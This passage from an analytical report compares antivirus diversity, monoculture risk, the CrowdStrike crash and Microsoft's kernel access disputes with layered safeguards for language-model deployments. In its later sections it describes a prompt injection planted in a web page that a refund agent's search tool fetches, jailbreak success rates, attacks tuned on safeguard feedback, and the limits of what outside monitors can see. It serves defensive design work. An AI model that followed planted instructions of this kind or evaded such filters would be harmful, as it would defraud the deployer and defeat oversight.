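
If protection caused the whole difference, covering everyone would cut the average from 2.08 to 1, a fall of about 52%. But some people will always switch off default protection. If 7.5% of computers stayed unprotected, as on Windows 8, the average would be 1.34, a fall of about 36%.

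By 2014 there was less room for improvement. On the Windows 8 computers in the second table, the average infection rate was about 0.86% a month. Lowering the rate to 0.6% for all of them would have prevented about 30% of infections, and replacing only the expired products would have prevented about 17%.

If the figures are right, these estimates are the most that protection could have achieved, since some of the gap between protected and unprotected computers probably has other causes.

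### Why the gap may not be the effect of antivirus

Malware sometimes disables a computer's antivirus software after infecting it. In *Latest Security Intelligence Report Shows 24 Percent of PCs are Unprotected*, Rains lists such malware as one of the main reasons computers lack protection. The removal tool would then find an infected computer with no working antivirus, even though the antivirus may have been working when the malware arrived.

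People who go without protection may also take more risks. On Windows 8, unprotected computers had 16.2 times the infection rate of protected ones, by far the largest gap for any version. Alyias and colleagues suggest that protection was especially valuable on Windows 8. But since Windows 8 came with antivirus, many unprotected users had probably turned it off, in some cases to run tools for pirating software. Such people would get more infections than average with any product. Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues compared antivirus products on computers in everyday use and found that the products' performance varied with the users' age, gender and socio-economic status.

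The version of Windows also affects infection rates. Microsoft (2013) reported that between 12% and 20% of computers encountered malware on each supported version, but XP had six times the infection rate of Windows 8. Older versions had more unprotected users, so comparing protected and unprotected computers across all versions partly measures the age of the software. Age can't explain the whole gap, because unprotected computers had at least 3.7 times the infection rate of protected ones running the same version.

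Infection rates also differ between countries. *National-level risk assessment* (Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, 2016) looked only at unprotected computers and found that infection was often less common in countries with more wealth, schooling and internet infrastructure, though the strength of these links varied a lot. The gap between protected and unprotected computers again remained within most countries that Alyias and colleagues examined. Unprotected computers had 8.6 times the infection rate of protected ones in Finland, 10.4 times in Japan and 14 times in Georgia. But antivirus does little against malware it doesn't recognize, however many people have it. In South Korea the ratio was only 1.6, because a wave of fake security software and related malware hit both groups in similar proportions.

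Microsoft's way of measuring infections could also make antivirus products, especially its own, look more effective than they were. The removal tool looks only for selected, common malware, which up-to-date products are likely to block. Defender can detect everything on the tool's list, according to *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015). If new malware gets past Defender because Microsoft doesn't know about it, the removal tool will probably miss it too and count the computer as clean. Asking an AI agent's own model to check the agent's work has much the same problem.

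Still, antivirus probably caused a good part of the gap. Microsoft reported that nearly 17% of computers with its real-time products encountered malware in the first half of 2013, and that the products blocked it. Some of that malware would presumably have infected an unprotected computer. The figures for expired products also fit this explanation, since a product that no longer gets updates about new malware should become less useful. But people who let a subscription lapse may be careless in other ways, and nobody appears to have tested the effect by giving antivirus to a random group of unprotected users.

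### Did a dominant vendor make countries less safe?

If built-in antivirus creates a monoculture, computers might be less safe in places where one vendor has most of the market. Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues tested this with data from about 32 million computers in 126 countries, collected from June to September 2014. One of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

Protection was strongly associated with fewer infections. Over the four months, the average infection rate was 1.33% for users whose protection stayed up to date and 21.43% for unprotected users. When the team analyzed several factors together, countries with more protected users had fewer infections, and countries where the largest vendor had a bigger share had more infections.

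The result about dominant vendors is fragile. On its own, the largest vendor's share correlated only weakly with infection (0.15), which could easily be chance. Among protected users, the correlation was 0.05. The link became significant only in an analysis that also included a measure of vendor diversity, and the two measures were so strongly correlated (−0.90) that their effects are hard to separate. In the same analysis, greater diversity also went with more infections, although that result fell just short of significance, and it would be hard for a dominant vendor and a diverse market both to be harmful.

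The 2014 study also couldn't have measured the effect of one product protecting most of the world's computers. Its data included 107 antivirus vendors, and the largest had 14% to 18% of protected computers worldwide, depending on the month.

### How good Defender became

Microsoft's antivirus was behind its best competitors for years after Windows 8. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test September 2016* (2016) ranked it last, with a detection rate of 99.0%, while twelve products reached 99.9%. Microsoft therefore missed about ten times as many of the 122,856 samples as the leaders did.

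Defender's later scores were better. Microsoft (2018) reported that it missed 2 of 5,680 samples in a test by another independent lab, AV-TEST. In a later round, AV-TEST gave it a perfect score for protection, performance and usability, according to PC Gamer's *Recent antivirus testing found Windows Defender to be a top performer*.

Defender's main weakness is that it relies heavily on Microsoft's servers. AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Defender was among the top products on computers with an internet connection. Without a connection, it detected 89.2% of samples, compared with 98.6% for several competitors, so it missed nearly eight times as many. Its protection against fraudulent websites also works best in Microsoft's own browser and email programs. In May 2026, the US government added several flaws in Defender to its list of vulnerabilities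 that attackers were known to be exploiting. Microsoft fixed them through Defender's normal updates, and AV-Comparatives notes that other vendors have had similar flaws.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable recent figure for Defender's share of users. OPSWAT (2015) ranked Microsoft first among 59 vendors in November 2015, ahead of Avast and Malwarebytes, but its data came from users of OPSWAT's own security tool. Defender has probably gained users since then, because it comes with every copy of Windows and the gap in quality has narrowed. It is unclear how close this has brought Windows to an antivirus monoculture.

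### Filling a gap or replacing a product

The case for built-in protection rests mostly on people who had none. Suppose the built-in product lets through half as many infections again as the other products on the market. With the 2012 figures, and assuming that the differences are causal, the average infection rates would be:

| Who uses the built-in product | Average infection rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody, and 24% of computers have no protection | 2.08 |
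| Only the 24% who had no protection | 1.12 |
| Everyone | 1.5 |

Infections fall most when only people who lacked protection get the built-in product and everyone else keeps what they have. If everyone switches to it, the average infection rate still falls, but the 76% who already had protection are worse off. Researchers who looked only at the average would count the switch as a success. The average would rise above its starting level of 2.08 only if the built-in product let through more than about twice as many infections as its competitors.

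Likewise, an online shop with no filter can gain from its provider's default, but the Windows figures don't suggest that a shop would gain by cancelling a working outside filter in favor of the provider's. The figures also don't measure the benefit of having both, because Windows normally runs one real-time antivirus product at a time, and Defender stops its real-time scanning when another vendor's product is active. Researchers have had to test several products on the same malware to find out how much a second one adds.

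## Did extra antivirus products catch more, and what did they cost?

Extra antivirus products caught more malware, though far less than if they had failed independently. They also raised more false alarms, and each one added powerful code that could crash a computer or let an attacker in.

### Ten engines on the same files

*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) describes a system that checks every new program with several antivirus engines at once. An engine is the part of an antivirus product that examines files. The system used ten ordinary engines from different vendors, plus two that run a file in isolation and monitor its behavior. The published detection rates cover only the ten ordinary engines, which together detected 98% of 7,220 pieces of malware collected over a year, compared with 83% for a single engine.

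Extra engines helped more with malware less than a week old, which vendors had little time to study. The last column below comes from multiplying the engines' separate miss rates.

| Number of engines | New malware missed, on average | Expected if the engines erred independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 16% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.006% |

About one new sample in 18 got past all ten engines, compared with about one in 18,000 if the engines had been independent. In multiplication-equivalent layers, an average pair was worth about 1.6 independent engines, and all ten were worth about three. Pairs of LLM judges scored 1.2 to 1.4 under Yang's strict count. Antivirus vendors may therefore differ somewhat more than language models do, although the two tests are too different to compare closely.

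Oberheide and colleagues advertise "35% better detection coverage against recent threats", which is the percentage-point difference between all ten engines combined and an average one. The best single engine caught 78.5% of the new samples, so a customer who already had it would have gained only about 16 points by adding the other nine.

Choosing the right engines mattered more than having many. The best three caught 93.6% of the new samples, almost as many as all ten. The worst three caught 69.1%, fewer than the best engine did alone.

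### Pairs and triplets that caught everything

Researchers at City University London and their collaborators ran a longer series of tests for *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009). They took 1,599 samples from honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attacks, and sent each one to VirusTotal, a web service that scans files with many vendors' engines. They repeated the scans daily for about a month and got results for 32 engines.

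They then calculated how every possible pair of engines would have done in a one-out-of-two design, which raises an alarm if either engine does. No single engine caught every sample on every day, but 91 of the 496 pairs (18%) did, and 163 pairs (33%) beat the best single engine. Pairing weak engines rarely helped much, since 14 of the 15 pairs among the six weakest engines stayed in the group with the worst detection.

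Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) reanalyzed the same data in *Diversity for Security*, leaving out the six weakest engines because they thought no administrator would choose them. Of the 325 possible pairs of the remaining 26 engines, 25% caught every sample. In a one-out-of-three design, where any of three engines can raise the alarm, 52% of the 2,600 possible triplets caught every sample. No sample got past more than 14 engines on the same day, so any 15 of the 26 would have caught them all.

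These perfect scores are less impressive than they sound. By the published miss rates, the best engine missed only one of the 1,599 samples, so pairing it with any engine that caught that sample would give a perfect score. Many of the samples were also near-copies. Gashi and colleagues found that 1,054 were probably disguised variants from 81 malware families.

Average miss rates are more informative. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) found in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that the average pair of engines missed about a tenth or less of what the average single engine missed, depending on which engines they included. That is a large gain, even if the engines were not independent.

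### How long a new threat goes undetected

The City tests covered signature scanning, which looks for patterns the vendor has already found in known malware. A new threat can therefore go undetected until the vendor writes a signature for it. Oberheide and colleagues measured this delay for one vendor, McAfee, using a year of its old signature files. McAfee eventually detected 5,147 of the 7,220 samples, after an average of 48 days.

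With two engines, a computer is at risk only until the faster vendor responds. If one vendor takes 20 days and the other takes three, the computer is exposed for three days. A second engine helps most when vendors are slow on different threats. Bishop and colleagues found in 2011 that this was often the case, even for the hardest tenth of the samples.

Engines also stopped detecting malware they had previously caught, and one did this with 586 samples. Gashi and colleagues suggest that vendors may have deleted some signatures because they caused false alarms. In one example, two engines each missed the same sample on several days, but both missed it on the same day only once. A classifier for a language model could likewise lose an ability when its developer retrains it, and a second filter with a different update schedule might catch what the classifier then misses.

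### Later tests and products that share an engine

Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the experiment with 922 samples from August 2012 and found smaller gains. After they dropped the seven weakest of 42 engines, under 12% of pairs and under 24% of triplets caught every sample.

A few very hard samples may explain much of the decline. At least one sample got past 31 of the 35 remaining engines, which by itself kept 465 of the 595 pairs from a perfect score. Yet the best engines each failed only about one check in 20,000. The share of perfect pairs mostly reflects the hardest malware in the collection, so it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary user would gain from a second engine.

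A second product from the same vendor often added very little. In *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*, Algaith, Gashi and colleagues (2016) tested nine vendors' full products and their VirusTotal versions on 3,605 samples. For AntiVir, AVG, F-Secure, Kaspersky and Microsoft, the VirusTotal version also missed over 90% of what the full product missed. The figure was only 46% for McAfee and 8% for Symantec.

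Seven of the nine full products missed more than their VirusTotal versions, and some detected a threat more than three weeks after those versions did. Algaith and colleagues suspect that vendors try out new signatures on VirusTotal before sending them to paying customers. If so, the full products missed some threats only because they received the signatures later.

Products with different names can also contain the same engine. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, lists 11 products that used BitDefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. A customer who bought two of them might have got much less diversity than the different names suggested. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines the labels different products give to malware, accounts for this by counting matching answers from related products as a single vote.

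Vendors also influence each other without sharing an engine. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports daily scans of 14,423 files by 65 engines for over a year. Some groups of engines gave highly correlated or even identical results, and some engines were very likely influenced by others. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarizes these results as five correlated groups and widespread copying among vendors. VirusTotal also shares samples with vendors, which improves detection but probably makes their products more alike.

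None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to a particular set of engines. Such an attacker could buy the same products and keep changing a file until none of them detected it. The City studies also left out the features of modern products that monitor how programs behave, which might catch some of what the signatures miss. Their results are therefore good evidence about ordinary malware already in circulation but weak evidence about targeted attacks.

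### More engines, more false alarms

To study false alarms, Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools, that at least one of their engines had wrongly flagged as malware. They then varied how many engines had to flag a file before the system blocked it.

| Engines that must object | Malware missed | Harmless files blocked, out of 12 |
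|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0 |

Requiring four engines to flag a file removed every false alarm and still missed far less than the 17% that a single engine missed. But the 12 files were chosen because they had caused trouble, so the table doesn't show how often users would see a false alarm. Running ten engines to get four flags is also expensive.

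Smaller groups of engines have less room to require agreement. When Bishop and colleagues required two of three engines to agree, the number of triplets that caught all the malware fell from 1,353 to 119. The average triplet still missed only about a fifth as much as a single engine. They tested only malware, so it is unclear whether the reduction in false alarms was worth the lost detection.

Zhu and colleagues found that some engines were especially prone to false alarms on obfuscated programs, whose code has been scrambled to make it hard to study. Companies often obfuscate legitimate software to protect it from copying. A one-out-of-two system that included one of these engines would raise all of that engine's false alarms, however few the other engine raised.

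### Running two products on one computer

Most home users could not get the benefit of two antivirus products by installing both, because Windows normally runs only one real-time scanner at a time. Two scanners that both intercept a file before it opens can slow the machine, interfere with each other or flag each other's files as suspicious.

CloudAV moved scanning to a central server. A small program on each computer sent unfamiliar files to the server, where each antivirus engine ran in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the others. A scan took about 1.3 seconds on average, but few files needed one because the system stored its earlier decisions. Machines in a university computer lab started about 20,500 programs a day, of which only about 217 were distinct.

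This arrangement required an organisation to pay for most of the engines and let the server see its users' files. A computer without a network connection couldn't get a new file checked, so the organisation had to decide whether to let the file run anyway. Oberheide and colleagues intended the service to supplement the antivirus software already on each machine.

Filters for language models are easier to combine than antivirus products, because two filters can scan the same email without competing for control of a computer. Each extra filter still adds cost, delay and false refusals, and each outside filter gives another company access to the text.

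### Security software as a way in

Antivirus software usually has extensive privileges on the computer it protects, and it must open files that may come from attackers. A flaw in the scanner can therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine. Oberheide and colleagues reported that researchers had found severe flaws in nearly every vendor's engine.

These flaws accumulate as products are added, much as false refusals do. If each product independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that attackers exploit this year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two products and 40% with ten. CloudAV limited the damage by isolating the engines, so an administrator could discard a compromised one and start a clean copy. Someone who installs several products directly on a computer doesn't have this protection.

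The Witty worm began to spread on March 19, 2004, through a flaw in firewall products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), a company independent of Microsoft. The products inspected network traffic for attacks, and the flaw was in the code that inspected messages from a chat program. Shannon and Moore report in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that the worm infected up to about 12,000 computers, most of them within 45 minutes. It also overwrote random parts of their disks until the computers stopped working.

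Every victim had installed security software, and the worm got in through a flaw in that software. A computer protected only by Windows' own firewall did not have this flaw. ISS had released a fix, but the flaw had become public only the day before the attack, so even fairly careful users had little time to install it.

Witty also weakens the argument that a less common product is safe because attackers will ignore it. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software, had infected at least 75,000 computers. The vulnerable ISS products ran on far fewer machines, but somebody still wrote a destructive worm for them. Using a less common product limits how many computers one flaw can expose, but its users can still be attacked.

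Researchers disagree about how Witty spread so fast at first. Shannon and Moore counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and concluded that the attacker must have had a list of targets or already controlled some computers. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) argues that the US military used the software Witty exploited to monitor large parts of its network, so a packet sent at random to any monitored address could infect the machine doing the monitoring. If that is right, monitoring so many addresses helped the software detect attacks but also made it much easier to infect.

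### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

A security product can also do great damage without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to the rules its software uses to detect attacks. Part of that software ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error in one program can crash the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

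That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was out of proportion to their number. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many machines kept crashing whenever they started, and staff had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike's independence from Microsoft was a good reason to use it as an extra detector, but so many large organisations chose it that it became a common cause of failure. A third product would not have helped them. One working product is enough to detect an attack, but other working products don't stop a faulty one in the kernel from crashing the computer. Microsoft responded partly by working to move security products out of the kernel.

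An outside filter for a language model doesn't need that much power. If it only receives text and returns a verdict, even a very bad update couldn't normally crash the shop's computers. The risk is greater if the shop gives the filter's vendor access to its mailbox or refund system, because an attacker who broke into the vendor could use that access against every shop that granted it.

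## What happens when one company controls both the safeguards and access to them?

An outside safeguard can check only the information that the company running the platform gives it. Microsoft and its rivals fought over this in 2006, when Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista and had just started selling its own antivirus software.

### Why PatchGuard worried the antivirus companies

To open a file or start another program, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. Some security products rewrote parts of the kernel to inspect system calls and stop suspicious ones. Malware rewrote the kernel too, often to hide itself.

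On 64-bit versions of Windows, PatchGuard stopped outside programs, malicious or not, from rewriting the kernel. Microsoft had shipped it in 64-bit versions before Vista, but the research firm Gartner expected customers to move to 64-bit computers quickly once Vista was out. According to CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors*, security companies objected that PatchGuard would stop them from monitoring system calls. Their newer products relied on that monitoring to judge programs by their behavior, which could catch malware that no vendor had a signature for yet.

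A spokesman for Symantec, then the largest antivirus company, called Microsoft's PatchGuard "a good idea, but it shuts us out" in Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006). Symantec asked for a supported way to get the same information, not for PatchGuard to be removed.

Outside vendors can have conflicts of interest too. Symantec also had a more commercial complaint, which Virus Bulletin's *Vista issues worry vendors* (2006) described as its main worry. Vista included Windows Security Center, a dashboard that warned users who had no working firewall or antivirus. Symantec wanted its own software to switch this dashboard off so that customers would see only the one they had paid for. Sophos, a British rival, accused Symantec's test software of "fibbing" to Microsoft's dashboard about the computer's protection to keep the warnings away.

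Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported that McAfee, another large antivirus company, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*. In an open letter later quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery, McAfee's chief executive warned of what would happen if Microsoft supplied both the operating system and its only protection: "when it fails, it fails for 97% of the world's desktops".

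### Microsoft's reply and the 2006 concession

Ben Fathi, who ran Microsoft's security technology unit, said the company had never supported outsiders' changes to the kernel. Such changes made Windows less stable, and the products that relied on them broke whenever Microsoft updated the kernel. Fathi also refused to add an off switch, because virus writers would be the first to use it, and Windows can't distinguish good code from bad once it is inside the kernel. Most security products already used supported interfaces, Fathi said, and Sophos agreed that it wasn't locked out of anything.

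Fathi told Hines in *Microsofts Fathi Responds to Vista Security Concerns* that Microsoft's own antivirus team worked no more closely with the Windows team than outside companies did. That may have been true, but the same rules can still affect companies differently. IT World Canada quoted Gartner's analysts, who called the vendors' concern legitimate and pointed out that PatchGuard didn't affect any Microsoft security product. The ban didn't hurt Microsoft because it sold nothing that judged programs by their behavior in this way.

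The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU, had fined Microsoft more than $600 million in 2004 and was watching Vista closely. Stratechery and others later wrote that Symantec filed a complaint about access to the kernel, but Symantec said at the time that it had made no formal complaint and had only answered the Commission's questions. Microsoft threatened to delay Vista in Europe but withdrew the threat within days.

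In October 2006, after advice from the Commission, Microsoft agreed to let rival products suppress duplicate alerts from the dashboard and to build new APIs that would give security products information from the kernel. Microsoft kept PatchGuard, but Jim Allchin, who ran the Windows business, said the APIs would allow vendors to monitor "certain kernel activity" without bypassing it, according to Softpedia's *Kernel Patch protection on 32-bit Windows systems?* The vendors got some of the information they had asked for but were still not allowed to change the kernel.

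Security vendors also had to wait for access. Microsoft delivered the dashboard interface within days, but it planned to release the kernel interfaces with Vista's first service pack, which it expected in early 2008, more than a year after businesses could first buy Vista in November 2006. In *Timing Remains an Issue with Microsofts New Vista APIs*, Hines (2006) reports that Symantec said it had requested the dashboard interface for two years, while Microsoft said it had heard these concerns only recently. Either way, Symantec couldn't finish its own product until Microsoft finished the interfaces, which shows that a platform owner can hold back a competitor through delay alone.

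### The 2009 undertaking was a separate agreement

After the CrowdStrike crash in 2024, a Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft couldn't legally close off Windows the way Apple had closed its own system. He blamed a 2009 agreement with the European Commission to give security companies the same access that Microsoft had. Many people then confused the events of 2006 with those of 2009. The Internet Governance Project, for example, wrote that Microsoft agreed in 2009 to open the kernel of the "about-to-be-globally-launched" Vista, but Vista had already been on sale for more than two years by then.

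The 2009 document, a public undertaking by Microsoft (2009), mostly concerns file formats, web standards and how Windows and Office exchange data with other companies' products. One paragraph requires Microsoft to document any Windows interface that its own security products call on, and to let other companies' security products use it. Microsoft's own summary of the undertaking, *Interoperability* (2009), doesn't mention security software. In *Microsoft welcomes European Commission market testing announcement*, Smith (2009) lists the requirement among the changes Microsoft made after feedback on its first draft, in this case from security vendors.

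The paragraph requires Microsoft to give rivals the same access its own products use, but it doesn't mention the kernel. If Microsoft's antivirus calls a kernel function to learn when a program starts, rivals must be able to call that function too. If Microsoft moved its own antivirus out of the kernel, the paragraph wouldn't require it to let rivals stay. The spokesman was therefore right that Microsoft couldn't shut competitors out of the kernel while staying in it, but the agreement didn't force Microsoft to leave the kernel open.

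Microsoft could also end the undertaking with a year's notice, from December 2019 at the earliest. The Commission rejected the idea that the undertaking had contributed to the crash. A spokesperson said that Microsoft had raised no security concerns with the Commission before or after the incident (Table.Media, *Microsoft mishap*, 2024). In September, the Commission added that Microsoft was free to "adapt its security infrastructure to respond to threats" (Crofts and Hirst, *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says*, 2024).

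### A way to work outside the kernel

Microsoft responded to the crash by building the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products run as ordinary programs. Windows itself monitors files, running programs and system settings, and when something relevant happens, it notifies the security product, which can then block the action. If the product crashes, it should no longer crash the whole computer.

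Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected vendors a private preview of the platform from July 2025. It became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Bitdefender and Sophos planned before the end of the year to release products that use it. CrowdStrike, ESET and three others were to follow in the first half of 2027. Microsoft planned a preview of Defender on the platform for the first quarter of 2027.

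Vendors that use the platform can still run code in the kernel, however. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection. David Weston, Microsoft's head of operating-system security, said in a 2025 interview for CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices* that the platform was "totally optional" and that vendors would still need kernel access in the short and even medium term. He described Defender as "just another vendor". No public rule appears to require Defender or its competitors to give up their kernel code, so they face equal limits mainly because those limits aren't yet binding.

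If Microsoft closes the kernel, it will be harder to judge whether it treats competitors equally. Microsoft decides which events the platform reports, and a competitor that needs another kind of event has to ask for it, much as Symantec did in 2006. Microsoft could also put a new protection into Windows itself, where limits on Defender wouldn't apply. To its credit, Microsoft asked vendors what they needed before building the platform, and dozens replied, some with specifications hundreds of pages long.

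Microsoft also sets the conditions for access. Vendors in its partner program must release updates gradually, monitor the results and test their plans for handling incidents. These rules are sensible, and gradual release would have greatly limited the CrowdStrike crash. But Weston says vendors that don't meet the requirements can't be partners and don't get access to these systems. This gives Microsoft power over companies that compete with Defender. BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* cites a critic who calls the whole effort strategic positioning. That could be true even if the crash also justified Microsoft's old unease about outsiders in the kernel, as Pavel Yosifovich, an independent Windows expert, told CIO Dive.

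The platform should limit the damage from a bug in one vendor's product, but the products that rely on it all get their information from the same Microsoft code. If that code fails to report some kind of activity, they could all miss it, however different their detection methods are.

### What model providers let an outside safeguard check

Model providers make similar decisions about access. A deployer's software sends text to the provider and gets a reply. An outside safeguard can receive anything that passes through that software, but not what stays on the provider's servers. The table shows what was typical of the large providers' hosted models in late 2025, though the details vary and change often.

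| Information | What an outside safeguard can get |
|---|---|
| Text that the deployer sends | All of it |
| The model's replies | All of them |
| Tool calls that the deployer's software carries out | All of them, before they run |
| Pages that the provider's own search tool reads | Often only addresses and short extracts |
| The model's reasoning | Usually a summary at most |
| The model's activations | Nothing |
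| The provider's decisions to block | Usually that a block happened, sometimes a category, rarely a score |
| The version in use | The model's name, but rarely the version of the filters around it |

For the shop's refund agent, the first three rows matter most. The shop's refund cap works just as well whatever the provider hides.

The row on search tools matters more as agents do more of their work on the provider's servers. Suppose the refund agent uses the provider's search tool to look up a courier's claims policy, and the page it finds contains hidden instructions. The provider fetches the page and passes it straight to the model, so the shop's filter can't check it first, as it could if the shop's own software had fetched the page. Only the provider's filter can stop the instructions before the model reads them, although the shop can still check any refund the model proposes.

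Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might show that an agent is about to follow an instruction from an email. OpenAI has hidden the full version since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival could use the reasoning to train its own model. That is a fair commercial reason, but hiding the reasoning leaves outside monitors with less evidence than OpenAI's own monitors have.

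Activations are the clearest case of unequal access. Anthropic's probe uses Claude's activations, which no outside vendor can get. With PatchGuard, by contrast, Microsoft denied its rivals something that its own products didn't use either. A rule like the one in Microsoft's 2009 undertaking would require Anthropic to offer outside vendors the same access to activations, but no major model provider seems to have made such a promise.

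Providers have good reasons not to hand over activations, which might help someone copy the model or practice attacks on it. Microsoft's 2006 concession, in which it agreed to supply information from the kernel without letting anyone change it, points to a possible compromise. A provider could run an outside vendor's probe on its own servers and return only the score. The vendor would choose the training data and the threshold, so its probe might catch different attacks than the provider's own probe does. But the vendor would still depend on the provider to run it, and an outage or a stolen password could disable both probes.

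### Safeguards that change without notice

A provider can change its filters at any time, and a deployer may not find out. Suppose the provider's filter and a shop's own filter each miss 10% of attacks, independently, so that 1% get past both. After complaints about false refusals, the provider loosens its filter, which now misses 20%, and the share of attacks that get past both doubles to 2%. If the shop receives two attacks a month, successful attacks would go from about one every four years to about one every two, too few for the shop to detect the change from its losses.

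Models change in this way too. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With a well-known jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 2% in March and 8% in June. A deployer that had designed its own filter to rely on GPT-3.5's refusals would have had slightly weaker protection by June.

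OpenAI gave those versions dated names, so a developer could keep using the older one for a while. Dated names help, but they identify only the model, not the filters around it. Anthropic, for example, revised Fable's biology safeguards separately from the model and announced the change. Even the model's name needs checking. Yang found that a different version of Claude had answered some of the requests in the test of LLM judges.

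The usual defense of this secrecy is that attackers read announcements too. Tests by McKenzie and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues support this defense, since the attacks in both used feedback from the safeguards. In 2006, an analyst raised a similar worry to CRN about Microsoft's kernel interfaces, asking what would happen if "the bad guys" used them.

This is a strong argument for hiding how a filter works, but a weaker one for hiding that it has changed. A provider could number each version of its filters and include the number in every reply, without saying what was different. An attacker would learn little from the number, but the shop would know when to repeat its tests. Microsoft's undertaking provided for free licenses to security vendors when an interface was too dangerous to publish. Providers could share sensitive details with vetted vendors on similar terms, though each additional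 vendor could leak them.

Providers also have a reputation to protect. Stratechery argued after the CrowdStrike crash that no company had a stronger reason than Microsoft to avoid such mistakes, since the public blamed Microsoft for one it hadn't made, though it acknowledged that a faulty Microsoft update could crash every Windows computer, instead of the 1% that CrowdStrike's did. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, made the opposite case in a post that Stratechery quoted. He pointed to Microsoft's earlier failure to properly protect its signing keys, which may have let a foreign attacker read customers' email. Prince wrote that if Microsoft ran both the applications and their security, customers would probably still have working email after a failure but would never know who else could read it.

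Prince's example shows where reputation works poorly. Customers notice an outage or a false refusal at once and complain. They may never notice an attack that a filter missed, or may not know which company to blame. A provider that responds only to complaints would therefore tend to loosen its filters over time. Public jailbreaks and tests by outside bodies such as the AI Security Institute give providers a reason to tighten their filters, but mostly against the severe harms that those bodies test. Few outsiders test whether a filter has become worse at spotting less severe harms such as refund fraud.

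### Pressure on a single provider

A government or large customer can get safeguards weakened more easily if one company controls them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop them, the department declared it a supply-chain risk and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

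The dispute is good evidence that such pressure happens and can be severe, but weaker evidence that it makes safeguards worse, because Anthropic refused. The dispute also concerned contract terms, which limit what a customer may do, and not directly the classifiers or refusal training that block prohibited uses. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department, so a customer that one provider turns down may go to another.

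A shop might not be affected even if its provider gave in. Anthropic already sells one model with two sets of safeguards, so it could loosen the safeguards for one customer without changing anyone else's. The shop would be at risk if a government demanded a change for all customers, or if the provider changed the model's training, which is harder to limit to one customer. A filter from another company would then still apply the shop's own rules, unless the government pressed that company too. The government would have to find and persuade many filter vendors instead of a few providers. A government could also demand that a provider block more than its customers want, and an outside filter can't undo a refusal.

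### Testing tools that a provider owns

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different problem, because deployers use Promptfoo to decide whether other safeguards are good enough. Suppose a bank builds one chatbot on an OpenAI model and another on a Google model, and tests both with Promptfoo. If the Google chatbot does worse, the bank may wonder whether OpenAI designed the tests to suit its own models. The results could favor OpenAI's models even if OpenAI didn't cheat. Its engineers know most about the attacks it has seen, and they could train its models against the kinds of attack Promptfoo uses. The models would then score well without being any better at resisting other attacks.

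The bank may also worry about who sees the results, since a red-teaming report lists ways to attack it. OpenAI might also learn about a rival's weaknesses from the report. Contracts and separate teams can limit this, but customers of Google or Anthropic have to trust their supplier's competitor to honor these limits.

Promptfoo's open-source version limits OpenAI's control. Anyone can read its tests, run them on their own computers and add others, and a rival that found a bias could publish it. If OpenAI neglected the project, other developers could continue from the last public version. However, in 2025 Promptfoo by default used its own servers to generate some of its attacks, so users who wanted to keep everything private had to turn that off. A testing tool also needs new attacks as old ones stop working, and OpenAI, which now employs the people who know the tool best, can decide which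 of their improvements to release.

An independent owner could still have a conflict of interest. A company that sells both tests and filters gains when its tests find problems that its filter can fix. The bank could learn more by running two testing tools whose owners have different interests. If OpenAI's tool and a filter vendor's tool find the same weakness in the Google chatbot, the weakness is probably real.

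## How can a deployer keep layers that fail separately?

A deployer can add layers that limit what an agent can do, regardless of what text it has read. These layers don't need to recognize an attack, so an email that fools both the model and the provider's classifier still can't get past them. They do little about harmful text, which requires filters. A deployer should choose those filters by counting the attacks that get past the whole set.

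### Limits on tools, money and data

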